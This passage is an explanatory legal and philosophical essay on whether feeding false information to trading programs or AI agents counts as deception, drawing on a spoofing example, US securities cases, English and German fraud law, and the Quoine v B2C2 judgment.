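# Deceiving machines: reliance, harm and honesty when the audience is a trading program or an AI agent

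## What fraud law means by deception and reliance

Fraud is the wrong of taking something from people, or causing them a loss, by deceiving them. To deceive, in the widest sense, is to mislead a receiver by a false or misleading message or act. For most of the history of fraud law, the receiver was a person who heard a sales pitch or read a letter. Today a computer program is often the first to read a share order, company filing, news headline or offer, and it may act before any person looks. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether misleading a program is deception, and about who is wronged if it is. Much of the argument has taken place in securities law, which governs trading in shares and similar investments, because its courts have had to decide actual cases.

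In a simple example, a share trades at about $10. The exchange keeps an order book, which is its list of offers to buy and sell at each price. One firm on the list is a market maker, which offers both to buy and to sell all day and earns the small gap between its two prices. It sets those prices with a trading program, which is software that places or changes orders without a human approving each one. A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares then enters a large buy order that he intends to cancel.

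| | Event | Program buys at | Program sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program offers to buy or sell 1,000 shares | $10.00 | $10.02 |
| 2 | The trader enters an order to buy 20,000 shares at $9.99 | $10.00 | $10.02 |
| 3 | Milliseconds later the program counts far more demand than supply and raises its prices | $10.03 | $10.05 |
| 4 | The trader sells 1,000 shares to the program | $10.03 | $10.05 |
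| 5 | The trader cancels the large order; the program lowers its prices and sells the 1,000 shares | $10.00 | $10.02 |

If the program had kept its first prices, it would have bought at $10.00, sold at $10.02 and earned $20. Instead, it paid $10.03 and lost $10. The $30 difference went to the trader. Traders call the tactic spoofing, and US law bans it by name in the futures markets. No human at the market maker saw the large order arrive or the price change.

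The facts do not settle whom the trader deceived. It may have been the firm behind the program, everyone who trades at the market's prices, or the program itself. Perhaps he deceived nobody, since a program has no beliefs to make false. Some would add that the program's owner simply chose to play a game and lost. It is also hard to say what was false. The large order was a real offer while it stood, and anyone could have sold the trader 20,000 shares at $9.99, but the order gave the misleading impression that he wanted them.

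### What an investor has to prove

American investors usually sue for securities fraud under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote to implement it. The rule forbids untrue statements and half-truths about material facts in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The investor must prove that the defendant told a material falsehood with a guilty state of mind, that the investor relied on it, and that it caused the investor a loss. Most of these elements come from the much older tort of deceit.

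Because fraud requires a falsehood, silence alone is not fraud. A company with no duty to disclose something may answer "no comment", which the U.S. Supreme Court treated as generally equivalent to silence in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). If the company says more than that, it must not mislead.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information available. The justices feared that a lower standard would lead managers to overwhelm shareholders with trivial information. For an event that may never happen, such as a merger still under discussion, the Court told judges to weigh how probable the event was against how much it would matter to the company. It rejected a rule that merger talks cannot be material until the two sides agree on price and structure. It also rejected a rule that a company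 makes any fact material by denying it, so a lie about something insignificant is not securities fraud.

Appeals courts are still rejecting shortcuts of this kind. The Third Circuit used to hold that a falsehood was immaterial if the share price fell only negligibly after the truth came out. Morrison Foerster's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026) reports that the court abandoned this rule on September 30, 2026, in a case against the biotech company Ocugen. Ocugen's shares had dropped 10.38% after it disclosed that it would restate its accounts, then recovered fully within two trading days, and the trial judge had dismissed the suit on that ground. Judges in the circuit must now consider the total mix of information. This has some practical importance in a market full of fast programs, because a price that drops and quickly recovers no longer proves by itself that a falsehood was immaterial.

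The guilty state of mind, which lawyers call scienter, separates fraud from honest error. It concerns the sender, so when the sender is human, the requirement is the same whether a person or a machine is at the receiving end. The trader in the example, for instance, knew that he would cancel.

Reliance is the requirement that is hard to apply to machines. To rely on a message is to act on it in a way one would not have acted otherwise. The Court in *Basic* treated reliance as the causal link between the defendant's misrepresentation and the plaintiff's injury. Goldberg and Zipursky (2013), in *The Fraud-on-the-Market Tort*, argue that the law of deceit requires more than a causal link, and that a plaintiff must be able to say "You tricked me!" They imagine a subcontractor who builds a house with poor materials and lies about them to the general contractor. The contractor sells the house without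 repeating the lie, and the buyer later pays for repairs. The lie was a necessary step towards the buyer's loss, but the buyer has no claim for deceit because the subcontractor tricked somebody else.

The two accounts of reliance have different implications when a program receives the false order. If reliance is only a causal link, the market maker can establish it, because the order caused its program to make a trade that lost money. But if reliance means that the defendant duped the plaintiff, someone has to explain how he duped a firm when none of its staff saw the order. Much of the later disagreement arises because people accept different accounts.

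Plaintiffs in fraud cases must prove loss and causation, which keeps the law from compensating people whom the lie did not hurt. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that investors who sue over a distorted price must prove both an economic loss and that the falsehood caused it. Paying too much for a share is not enough, because the buyer may resell it at the same inflated price. If the share price falls later, the cause may be something else, such as a bad harvest or a general slump.

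### Why prosecutors need less

Criminal law drops some of these elements. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), which concerned the federal statutes on mail, wire and bank fraud, the U.S. Supreme Court said that reliance and damages "plainly have no place in the federal fraud statutes", because the statutes punish the scheme to defraud, whether or not it works. But the Court did require a material falsehood, meaning one that could have influenced its target. The government had argued that intent to deceive was enough. The Court rejected this because Congress had written the word "defraud", and common-law fraud required a material falsehood.

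*Neder* also repeats the general definition of materiality, under which a false statement is material if it tends to influence, or could influence, a decision of the "decisionmaking body to which it was addressed." The Seventh Circuit's model jury instruction on mail and wire fraud, *18 U.S.C. §§ 1341 & 1343 Definition of Material*, allows jurors to find a falsehood material even if it influenced nobody and the alleged victim never relied on it, as long as it could have had that influence.

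A prosecutor who charges the trader under these statutes over the false order therefore need not prove that the program relied on anything. The remaining question is whether a program can count as the addressee. "Decisionmaking body" could stretch to cover a firm together with its software, but the jury instruction refers to the person or victim addressed. A footnote in *Neder* quotes another definition, from a standard summary of American tort law, that seems to fit surprisingly well. Under its second branch, a matter is material if the speaker knows that the recipient is likely to treat it as important, even though a reasonable man would not. A trader who has worked out that a certain program overreacts to large orders has this kind of knowledge. But the drafters, writing in the 1970s, surely had gullible people in mind, so the fit proves little about what a court would decide.

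The SEC, too, can sue without proving that any investor relied on the falsehood, so reliance is mainly a problem for private plaintiffs. According to the law firm Dechert, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* in June 2026 that the agency may make wrongdoers hand over their unlawful profits without showing that investors lost money. For this purpose, a victim is someone who has suffered "an interference with protected interests".

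### How an investor can rely on a statement nobody showed him

*Basic* gave private plaintiffs their most important help. From September 1976, officers of Basic Incorporated discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering. In October 1977 Basic's president told a Cleveland newspaper that the company was not negotiating a merger, and twice in 1978 the company announced that it knew of nothing to explain the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 the board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, arguing that the denials had held the price down.

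If each shareholder had to prove that he read a denial and sold because of it, they could not sue as a class, since thousands of individual questions would swamp the common ones. By four votes to two, with three justices taking no part, the Court let them presume reliance. Its reasoning is known as the fraud-on-the-market theory. When a company makes a material falsehood public and its shares trade in an efficient market, where prices reflect public information, the price reflects the falsehood too and differs from what it would have been had the company told the truth. An investor who buys or sells at that price, trusting that no fraud has distorted it, therefore relies on the falsehood.

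So a Basic shareholder who never read the Cleveland paper could still claim to have relied on what it printed. Quoting a Texas court, the majority described the market as "the unpaid agent of the investor", which processes the available information and reports the result as a price. Under American securities law, an investor has since been able to rely on a statement through an intermediary that is not a person.

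Someone still has to take in the statement before it can affect the price. The Supreme Court declined to choose among economic theories, and said in a footnote that it needed to believe only that "market professionals generally consider most publicly announced material statements". In 1988 those professionals were people, but the reasoning works just as well if a program scans the announcement and trades on it, provided that the price moves. The justices had no reason to ask whether the word "consider" requires a mind.

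A defendant can rebut the presumption by breaking any link between the misstatement, the price and the plaintiff's trade. Basic could have shown that the market makers knew the truth about the merger talks, so its denials never affected the price. It could have shown that credible news of the talks had leaked and wiped out the denials' effect, which would have rebutted the presumption for everyone who traded afterwards. It could also have rebutted the presumption for individual plaintiffs who did not rely on the integrity of the price, such as a shareholder who disbelieved the denials and thought the shares underpriced, but sold anyway for fear of an antitrust fight.

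Justice White, in dissent, doubted that the last link holds even for ordinary investors. He wrote that many people trade because they think the price is wrong, and he could not see how trusting a price's "integrity" differed from accepting the price. Basic's shares had risen from $20 to just over $30 during fourteen months of denials, so many buyers must have disbelieved the denials, yet some of them could now collect damages for having been misled. He also expected rebuttal to be almost impossible in practice, which would turn the rule into a kind of investor insurance. The majority conceded some awkwardness, since false denials should not distort the price in an efficient market for fourteen months, but left the matter for trial.

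### What Halliburton II kept and added

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to these doubts in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), usually called *Halliburton II* because the same dispute had come before the Court before. Investors accused the oil-services company Halliburton of playing down its asbestos liabilities and overstating its construction revenue and the benefits of a merger. Halliburton asked the Court to overrule *Basic*.

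The Court refused, more out of respect for precedent than in defence of the economics, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* Chief Justice Roberts wrote that studies showing that markets are often inefficient did not amount to a fundamental shift in economic theory, and that *Basic* had in any case relied on only a "fairly modest premise". The investor therefore still has to show that the falsehood was publicly known, that it was material, that the shares traded in an efficient market, and that he traded after the falsehood and before the truth came out. The Court also rejected Halliburton's fallback proposal, which would have made investors prove directly that the falsehood had moved the price.

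The Court also let defendants show earlier, before the judge certifies the class, that the falsehood had no effect on the price. Otherwise, it observed, a class could go forward on proof that the share price generally responds to news, even if the defendant could prove that it had not responded to this news. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Gives More Tools for Defendants to Challenge Class Certification* reports that in 2021, in a case against Goldman Sachs, the Court put the burden on the defendant to persuade the judge, on the balance of the evidence, that there was no price impact. The *Harvard Law Review* comment predicted that the new defence would change few outcomes, because most alleged falsehoods move the price at least a little. But it does sometimes succeed. A&O Shearman's *Northern District of California Denies Class Certification* (2026) reports that a battery company defeated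 the presumption this way in April 2026.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Scalia and Alito, would have overruled *Basic*. He thought its claim about prices was shaky and its claim about investors "simply wrong". The majority's reply to the second charge shows how little can count as reliance. A value investor buys a share because he thinks the market has mispriced it. The majority answered that even he expects the price to reflect public information eventually, since he could not otherwise profit from being right, and it treated that expectation as enough. This reasoning is harder to apply to a fund whose model takes no view of what a company is worth.

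Dechert finds lower courts divided on whether shares driven up by online enthusiasm meet the efficient-market condition. A judge in Washington, D.C., refused to apply the presumption to shares in the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond, which had soared after a large shareholder posted a moon emoji, because the price had stopped reflecting information about value. In another case, a Michigan judge held that "meme stocks and efficient markets are not mutually exclusive". A Florida court's 2023 ruling is the closest to the false order. Investors accused the trading platform Robinhood of manipulating prices by restricting purchases. The judge declined to create a modified presumption for cases in which defendants manipulate a price directly, but noted that some jurists had been open to one. The presumption's conditions were built for announcements about a company, so they fit an order to buy 20,000 shares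 rather badly.

The Court in *Basic* says that it kept the reliance requirement and changed only how investors prove it. Goldberg and Zipursky think that it created a new tort, under which investors recover for losses that an intentional falsehood causes through the price, whether or not they relied on it. This seems the better description of the shareholder who never saw a denial, since nobody tricked him into a belief about mergers. But under the Court's version, a defendant can still defeat a plaintiff who traded without caring whether the price was honest, and that plaintiff would win under a pure causation rule. The Court's version therefore requires a trusting investor at the end of the chain but little of the links in between. In the false-order case, the program is at the end of the chain because it made the losing trade itself.

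### Three kinds of machine reader

Programs differ a good deal in what they do with a message. Basic's September 1978 announcement that management was "unaware of any present or pending company development" behind the trading illustrates these differences.

A program with fixed rules does what a programmer wrote down beforehand. It might search headlines for a company's name near the word "merger" and buy when it finds both. Basic's wording would not trigger such a rule, because it does not contain the word "merger". The market maker's program in the table could be equally simple, raising both prices by three cents if buy orders outnumber sell orders ten to one. Anyone who can read the code can see which messages will change what the program does and by how much, and can therefore tell whether a given falsehood mattered.

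A learned model has no such line of code. Its builders fit it to past data, such as thousands of announcements and the price changes that followed, and the fitting sets numerical weights that turn a new announcement into a forecast. If denials of this sort often came before takeovers in that data, the model may forecast a rise. It may also respond to the length of the text or the hour of release. Its builders can measure how it responds to a message, but they did not choose that response and often cannot explain in words why a particular message changed the forecast.

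An AI agent is a system built on a language model that buys, sells or negotiates for someone, its principal. It can read the whole announcement, compare it with the earlier denial and the unusual trading volume, and conclude that the company is hiding something. White thought that clever investors had done this with Basic. A sender can also address an agent in words, answer its questions and lie in the answers. This is much closer to the face-to-face dealing that the old law of deceit addressed than any order flashed at a market maker.

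## The view that only a person can be deceived

People who think that only a person can be deceived hold that a program turns inputs into outputs without believing anything. They would say that an AI agent only appears to wonder whether a company's denial is true when it compares the denial with the company's trading volume. In their view, someone who feeds a program a falsehood may well do something wrong, but does not deceive it.

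### Deception as a false belief

The view starts from the meaning of "deceive". *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's survey of the philosophical literature in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes is therefore still a lie, but it doesn't count as deception.

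In the example of the $10 share, the trader acted intentionally and got the higher price he wanted, but the false belief seems to be missing. The market maker's program correctly counted an extra 20,000 shares on the buying side and raised its prices by a fixed rule. That rule explains everything the program did, so we don't need to add that it came to believe somebody wanted those shares.

Some philosophers also require the deceiver to work through evidence. On this view, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove there are vampires in England and Ben is convinced by reading it, but not if he produces the same belief by operating on Ben's brain. A defender of the person-only view can say that the false order is more like the operation, because it changes a number in a calculation that includes no check on whether to trust the order. This argument works well for programs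 that follow fixed rules, but it is less convincing for an agent that asks a seller questions and checks the answers against other documents.

The belief requirement also keeps the word "deceive" from applying to every mechanism that responds to a misleading input. Someone who holds an ice cube against a thermostat turns on the heating in a warm room, but few people would say that he deceived the thermostat. In 1972 an English trial judge ruled that jamming a parking meter with the ring from a beer can was not deception. If a response to a false signal were enough for deception, it would be hard to distinguish a confidence trick from picking a lock.

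The traditional definition does not mention persons, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it covers anything that can have beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants. By itself, the definition excludes programs only if they have no beliefs, and philosophers who define belief by behaviour would dispute that they have none.

### Lying as a breach of faith

Definitions of lying exclude machines more directly. On the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement to another person, believing it to be false and intending that person to believe it. Mahon concludes that people cannot lie to anything they believe is not a person, and gives goldfish, dogs and robots as examples. But a customer who types false answers into a bank's cash machine can still lie to the people at the bank through the machine.

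On this view, whether a speaker can lie depends on whom he thinks he is addressing. A man who mistakes a wax dummy for a person can lie to it. By the same reasoning, a seller can lie to a buyer's chatbot if he takes it for a human employee, but he cannot lie to a human employee he takes for a chatbot. This is an odd result for online markets, where people often don't know whether they are dealing with a person or a chatbot. Other philosophers would relax the requirement that the speaker believe he is addressing a person. They point to a homeowner who hears a noise at night and shouts that he is bringing his rifle, although he has no rifle and there may be no burglar. A trader who sends a false order to an exchange is in much the same position, since he cannot tell whether a person will look at it.

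In *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan call lying, unlike other kinds of deception, "essentially a breach of faith". On their account, a speaker asserts something when he states it in conditions that he believes justify the hearer in thinking both that he accepts it and that he means the hearer to think so. The assertion gives the hearer a right to expect that the speaker believes what he said. Lying is a breach of faith because the liar gets his victim to place faith in him and then violates that right.

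The person-only view has a moral basis as well as a verbal one. A lie exploits the victim's trust, but a trading program trusts no one, and it is hard to see how it could have a right to sincerity. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, similarly argued that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely. He concluded that one cannot lie to children or "Madmen", who he thought lacked that right. His critics object that telling a child a harmful falsehood is wrong whatever we call it. Likewise, giving a program false information that causes harm may be wrong even if it does not count as deception.

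### How the courts applied the idea

English judges reached a similar position with little philosophical argument. In 1903 Mr Justice Buckley defined deceiving as inducing "a man to believe that a thing is true which is false". When Parliament rewrote the law of theft in 1968, it replaced the term "false pretences" with "deception". The committee behind the change wanted to direct attention to the effect on the victim's mind, a test that would soon be awkward to apply to self-service machines.

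In *Davies v Flackett* (1973), the defendant drove out of a car park without paying after somebody else lifted the automatic exit barrier by hand. Prosecutors charged him with obtaining a pecuniary advantage by deception and lost. The case stands for the proposition that one cannot deceive a machine because it has no mind, though there is some doubt about whether this holds under the Theft Acts. It is weak support for that proposition because nobody gave the barrier a false message. In 1978 Parliament created a more suitable offence, making off without payment where payment on the spot is expected.

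*Kennison v Daire* (1986), a High Court of Australia case, involved something closer to a falsehood. A customer closed his bank account but kept his card, and later used it to take $200 from one of the bank's cash machines. The machine was offline, so it could not check his account. The bank had programmed it to pay up to $200 when offline to anyone with a card and the matching number. Prosecutors charged him with larceny, the old name for theft, and won. He argued that the bank had consented to the withdrawal by programming the machine that way. The judges answered that the bank had plainly not agreed to pay people without accounts, and that a machine could not consent on its behalf. So the machine's lack of a mind, which meant it could not be fooled, helped the prosecution.

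The English court in *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004) also accepted that deception requires a human mind. Germany wanted Matthew Holmes extradited on suspicion of deception, and he argued that the evidence did not show an offence under English law, where the relevant offence was obtaining a money transfer by deception. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2004), a note from a London solicitors' association, the judges held that an account is credited only when the credit is unconditional. If the bank puts a reservation on the money until someone confirms the transfer, the credit comes when the bank lifts the reservation. So even if a computer moved the money, a lie may have deceived the person who confirmed the transfer. If no person is involved, theft or an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 would be the natural charge.

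The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, summed up the position in *Legislating the Criminal Code: Fraud and Deception* (1999). It thought it settled that a deceit "can only be practised on a human mind", but admitted that there was little direct authority. The practical result depended on what the machine supplied:

| What the customer obtains dishonestly | From a person he misleads | From a machine |
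|---|---|---|
| Goods | Obtaining property by deception | Theft |
| A service | Obtaining services by deception | Often no offence |

Using a false coin in a vending machine was theft, just as breaking the machine open was. Using one in a launderette's washing machine was not, because a wash is a service and can't be stolen, so prosecutors had to rely on charges such as dishonestly using electricity. In 1993 the Commission asked banks, insurers and British Telecom whether a new offence was needed for giving false information to machines, and concluded that it was not. By 1999, when people were buying theatre tickets by keying card numbers into automated systems, the Commission had changed its mind.

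### When the person behind the till does not care

English courts had by then stretched the idea of deception in cases where a person accepted the payment. Charles used a cheque guarantee card to buy gambling chips when he had no authority to overdraw his account. The club's manager testified that the club did not ask about customers' credit, because the card guaranteed payment. Lambie went over her credit card limit in a shop, whose manager insisted that the state of the customer's account did not concern her. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld deception convictions in both cases, reasoning that honest staff would have refused the cards if they had known the truth.

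This is awkward for the person-only view. If a shop assistant who never thinks about the customer's authority has been deceived, the test seems to be what she would have done if she had known the truth, and one can apply that test to a program too. The Commission called this "constructive deception" and thought it rested on a fiction. It wanted to treat deception as a real psychological fact and to punish card fraud differently, for instance as imposing a debt on the bank without its consent. Someone who takes the belief requirement seriously should probably agree that Charles and Lambie deceived nobody at the till.

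### Two ways to close the gap

Legislatures that accepted the belief requirement could still punish people who exploited machines, as Germany did with a separate offence. Section 263 of its criminal code, the ordinary fraud provision, applies to a person who seeks an unlawful gain and damages someone's assets by using false facts to cause or maintain an error. German lawyers read this as a sequence in which the deception produces an error, the mistaken person disposes of assets, and a loss follows. A computer makes no error in this sense, so the error requirement is not met.

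In 1986 the German parliament added section 263a, on computer fraud. It still requires an unlawful purpose and a loss, but the offender must influence the result of a data-processing operation rather than cause a person's error. The offender can do this through incorrect programming, incorrect or incomplete data, unauthorised use of data, or other unauthorised interference. The basic maximum sentence is five years, as for ordinary fraud.

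German law does not treat a machine as being deceived, but it still uses a comparison with a person to judge conduct towards one. To decide whether someone used data "without authority", Germany's Federal Court of Justice asks whether the same conduct towards a human clerk would have been deceptive.

The UK instead took the victim's belief out of the offence. The Law Commission's *Fraud* (2002) recommended an offence of fraud that a person could commit by dishonestly making a false representation, whether or not anyone believed it. It also recommended a separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly. The Commission had earlier suggested widening "deception" to include giving false information to machines, but respondents persuaded it that this was too artificial. Of the 28 responses that dealt with services obtained without deceiving anyone, only one, from the civil-liberties group Liberty,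 opposed a new theft-like offence. Liberty argued that a human being is nearly always deceived. Ministers agreed with the Commission, and Baroness Scotland (2004) told Parliament that a machine "has no mind and so cannot be 'deceived'".

Parliament enacted both offences in the Fraud Act 2006, with an addition that the Commission had thought unnecessary. Under section 2(5), a court may treat a representation as made once someone submits it, or anything that implies it, to a machine or system designed to receive, pass on or respond to messages, even if no person is involved. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) give the example of a person who enters a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The section also covers a false letter that enters the postal system but never reaches a reader.

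The offence is complete when a person dishonestly makes the representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intends to gain by it or to cause someone else a loss or a risk of loss. No gain or loss has to result. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* state that it is "immaterial" whether a merchant who accepts a misused card is deceived. The offence also covers representations about the sender's state of mind. An English prosecutor could therefore argue that the trader in the share example, by placing his order, told the exchange's computer that he wanted to buy. The dispute would be about whether the order implied this and whether he was dishonest, not about what the computer believed.

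New South Wales took the approach the Commission had rejected and widened the definition of deception to include causing a computer or machine to respond in a way that the person has no authority to cause. Stacks Law Firm's *Was the man who made a bank withdrawal of 2 million* describes a customer who withdrew about $2 million that he did not have. He had not misled the bank, so prosecutors relied on the wider definition and won at trial. The appeal court acquitted him in 2016. The case had come to depend on whether the terms of his account authorised the withdrawals. That question is sensible but has little to do with deception, which suggests that the Commission was right to worry about diluting the word's meaning.

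### The clerk and the software that replaces her

Under these laws, someone who cheats a machine can still be charged with theft, computer misuse or fraud by false representation, none of which requires that the machine be deceived. The person-only view therefore does not let people cheat machines freely. It concerns what kind of wrong someone has done, and a person who holds it can favour severe punishment.

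The view that only a person can be deceived is harder to defend in cases where only the receiver changes. Suppose a customer falsely tells a booking clerk that he is a pensioner and gets a cheaper ticket. The following week the company replaces the clerk with software, and the customer types the same lie into a form and gets the same discount. His intention, his words and the company's loss are unchanged. On the person-only view, he deceived the clerk but deceived nobody the second week, although he may not have noticed that the clerk had gone.

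An English judge found this sort of result hard to accept in a civil case about discounts on Renault cars. A firm called Fleetpro ran a scheme for members of the airline pilots' union and their families. Over ten months it placed orders for 217 cars, which were entered into Renault's computer system, and Renault sued over abuse of the scheme. According to Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, the judge accepted that a person can commit deceit by lying to a machine. Renault still lost because it had profited from the abuse. The ruling shows that the principle the Commission called settled was open to challenge, at least outside the criminal law.

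Defenders reply that the customer with the false discount committed the same wrong in both weeks by underpaying, and that this wrong is not deception. The Law Commission wrote that when someone gets a service by giving false information to a machine, the heart of the matter is "the taking of a valuable benefit without paying for it". It compared a thief who puts a foreign coin into a vending machine with one who opens the machine with a screwdriver. The Commission thought it would be absurd to treat them differently because one of them made a "misrepresentation" to the machine. Likewise, it hardly matters whether someone gets into a paid website by typing a subscriber's password or by bypassing the password page. In the first week the customer also tricked a clerk, who could reasonably feel betrayed and might get into trouble with her employer. The second week had no such victim, which is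 why defenders don't call it deception.

This reply seems good where someone takes goods or services without paying properly, but it is much weaker in the market maker's case. The trader delivered the 1,000 shares he sold and owed nothing. He did not steal the $10.03 a share, because the firm's program had offered that price to everyone, whereas the bank in *Kennison* had never agreed to pay people without accounts. He also did not break into a computer, since the exchange allowed him to place orders. Without the false order, this would be an ordinary sale, so the misleading input is the only wrong and the comparison with the screwdriver fails.

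A defender of this view can still condemn the trader for breaking a rule against spoofing, since a legislature may ban a tactic without calling it deception. But to explain why the tactic deserved a ban, the defender would have to point to a person the order misled, or to some harm other than deceiving a program.

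## The view that the person behind the machine is deceived

The obvious candidate is whoever runs the program. In the share example, the market maker chose to trade through software, and the false order cost the firm money. People who say that the trader deceived the firm can agree that its program believed nothing. They regard the program as a channel, like a letter box, and hold that anyone who feeds it a falsehood misleads the person or firm acting through it. On this view, the customer who falsely claimed to be a pensioner deceived the company in both weeks, because the clerk and the online form were both ways of reaching the company.

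### Lies that reach the victim indirectly

A liar can be liable to a victim he never spoke to. In the English case *Langridge v Levy* (1837), a father told a gun seller that he wanted a gun for himself and his sons. The seller falsely assured him that it was safe and that a well-known gunsmith had made it. The gun burst in one son's hand, and the son won damages even though the seller had lied only to the father. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the summary of American tort law that the Supreme Court quoted in *Neder*, contains a similar rule. Someone who lies must compensate a person he never addressed if he had reason to expect that his listener would pass the lie on and that it would influence that person's dealings. The rule does not help Goldberg and Zipursky's house buyer, since nobody passed the lie on to him.

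The trader certainly expected his order to influence the market maker's dealings. But the program acted on the order without passing it on to anyone at the firm.

Agency law offers a closer analogy. Courts treat a principal as knowing what an agent learns about matters within the agent's job. If a purchasing manager finds out that a machine is faulty, the company can't buy it and later claim it didn't know. Likewise, a seller who lies to the manager about the machine has deceived the company, even if its directors never hear of the purchase. If the program is like the purchasing manager, the trader deceived the market maker. But the manager believed the lie, so a court can attribute his belief to the company, whereas a program that is only a channel has no belief to attribute.

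### Whose act it is when software makes the contract

A program's acts are easier to attribute to a person than beliefs are, and legislatures have already passed laws that do so. Almost every US state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). West Virginia's version, set out in the Legislature's *Automated transaction*, allows two parties' programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also upholds such contracts, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute does not explain what makes an action attributable, as the web-agent company TinyFish points out.

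In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to copy into their own statutes (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated system's action is. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a judge may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not know about the system's individual operations. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will", and it avoided the word "decision" for what a system produces, in case it suggested otherwise. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a Commonwealth effort to make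 adoption easier.

So the market maker could not disown its purchase at $10.03 merely because nobody was watching. But article 7 does not settle what the firm believed when it bought. The drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind, and one suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which the system was deployed. They dropped the idea because existing legal requirements vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

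An optional article 8 might help some victims. It stops the other party from relying on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The article also covers outputs that third parties have interfered with. The trader knew that the market maker did not want to pay extra because of imaginary demand, but the market maker built its program to raise prices by a few cents when large orders arrive, so it could hardly call the rise unexpected. It would have a better case if the false order had made the program pay $100 a share, though even then article 8 would only release it from the purchase.

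### Quoine v B2C2

Judges have had to consider what principals believe when only their programs are trading. The fullest discussion is in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The case concerned mistake, which can release a party from a contract, rather than fraud.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which customers could trade ether for bitcoin. It also made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades itself, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program, which lost its price feed and stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days the order book thinned out.

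B2C2, another market maker, used software that calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the order book. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written most of the software and foreseen that the book might one day be empty, so he gave the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Because the order book was thin on 19 April, Quoine's platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. The platform automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades the customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

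Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known this. The judges ruled for B2C2 by four votes to one. Its software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so they judged B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the software until the trades, because a programmer might discover a mistake later and let his program go on exploiting it. Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had not thought about customers with loans, and he learned of the breakdown only after the trades.

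Lord Mance, who dissented, objected that this test required Boonen either to foresee these particular trades or to believe in advance that any trade at his fallback price must be a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. The answer was easy because Boonen, of B2C2, emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades, since no third party's interests were affected. The majority had rejected a similar test as artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade without a human checking each contract, and neither had bargained for a right to review the results.

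Some of this reasoning carries over to fraud, because it means that a principal can be mistaken about a trade he knows nothing about, through a belief he already held about the system. The trial judge found that the customers held a mistaken belief about the price, although neither of them knew about the trades. A co-founder of one customer, Pulsar, testified that the firm had never contemplated trading at prices so far from the market. The majority let this finding stand and added that the customers' real belief was that the platform would not fail. It compared the breakdown to a falsehood told by Quoine to the customers.

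The majority also held that the customers' mistake did not count because it concerned the circumstances of the trades rather than their terms, but fraud law has no such limit. The judgment quotes *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case about a sale of oats, in which the court said that a buyer is bound by the sale despite his own wrong assumption unless the seller is guilty of fraud or deceit. If the market maker was mistaken about the demand for the shares, it would probably lose a claim for mistake but might still win one for deceit.

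The test of the programmer's knowledge would also be useful if the trader had used his own program to place the false order. According to the majority, someone who designs a program to exploit other people's mistakes has the relevant knowledge even if the mistakes come later. Automating the fraud would therefore not make the trader's state of mind innocent.

### What the principal believed

The customers in *Quoine* had a broad belief, and the trades clearly contradicted it. The market maker's position is weaker because nobody there had any belief about the order for 20,000 shares. Its staff may have believed that most orders on the exchange were genuine, but that belief was true and remained true after the trader placed a false order. They can hardly have believed every order was genuine, since spoofing is well known.

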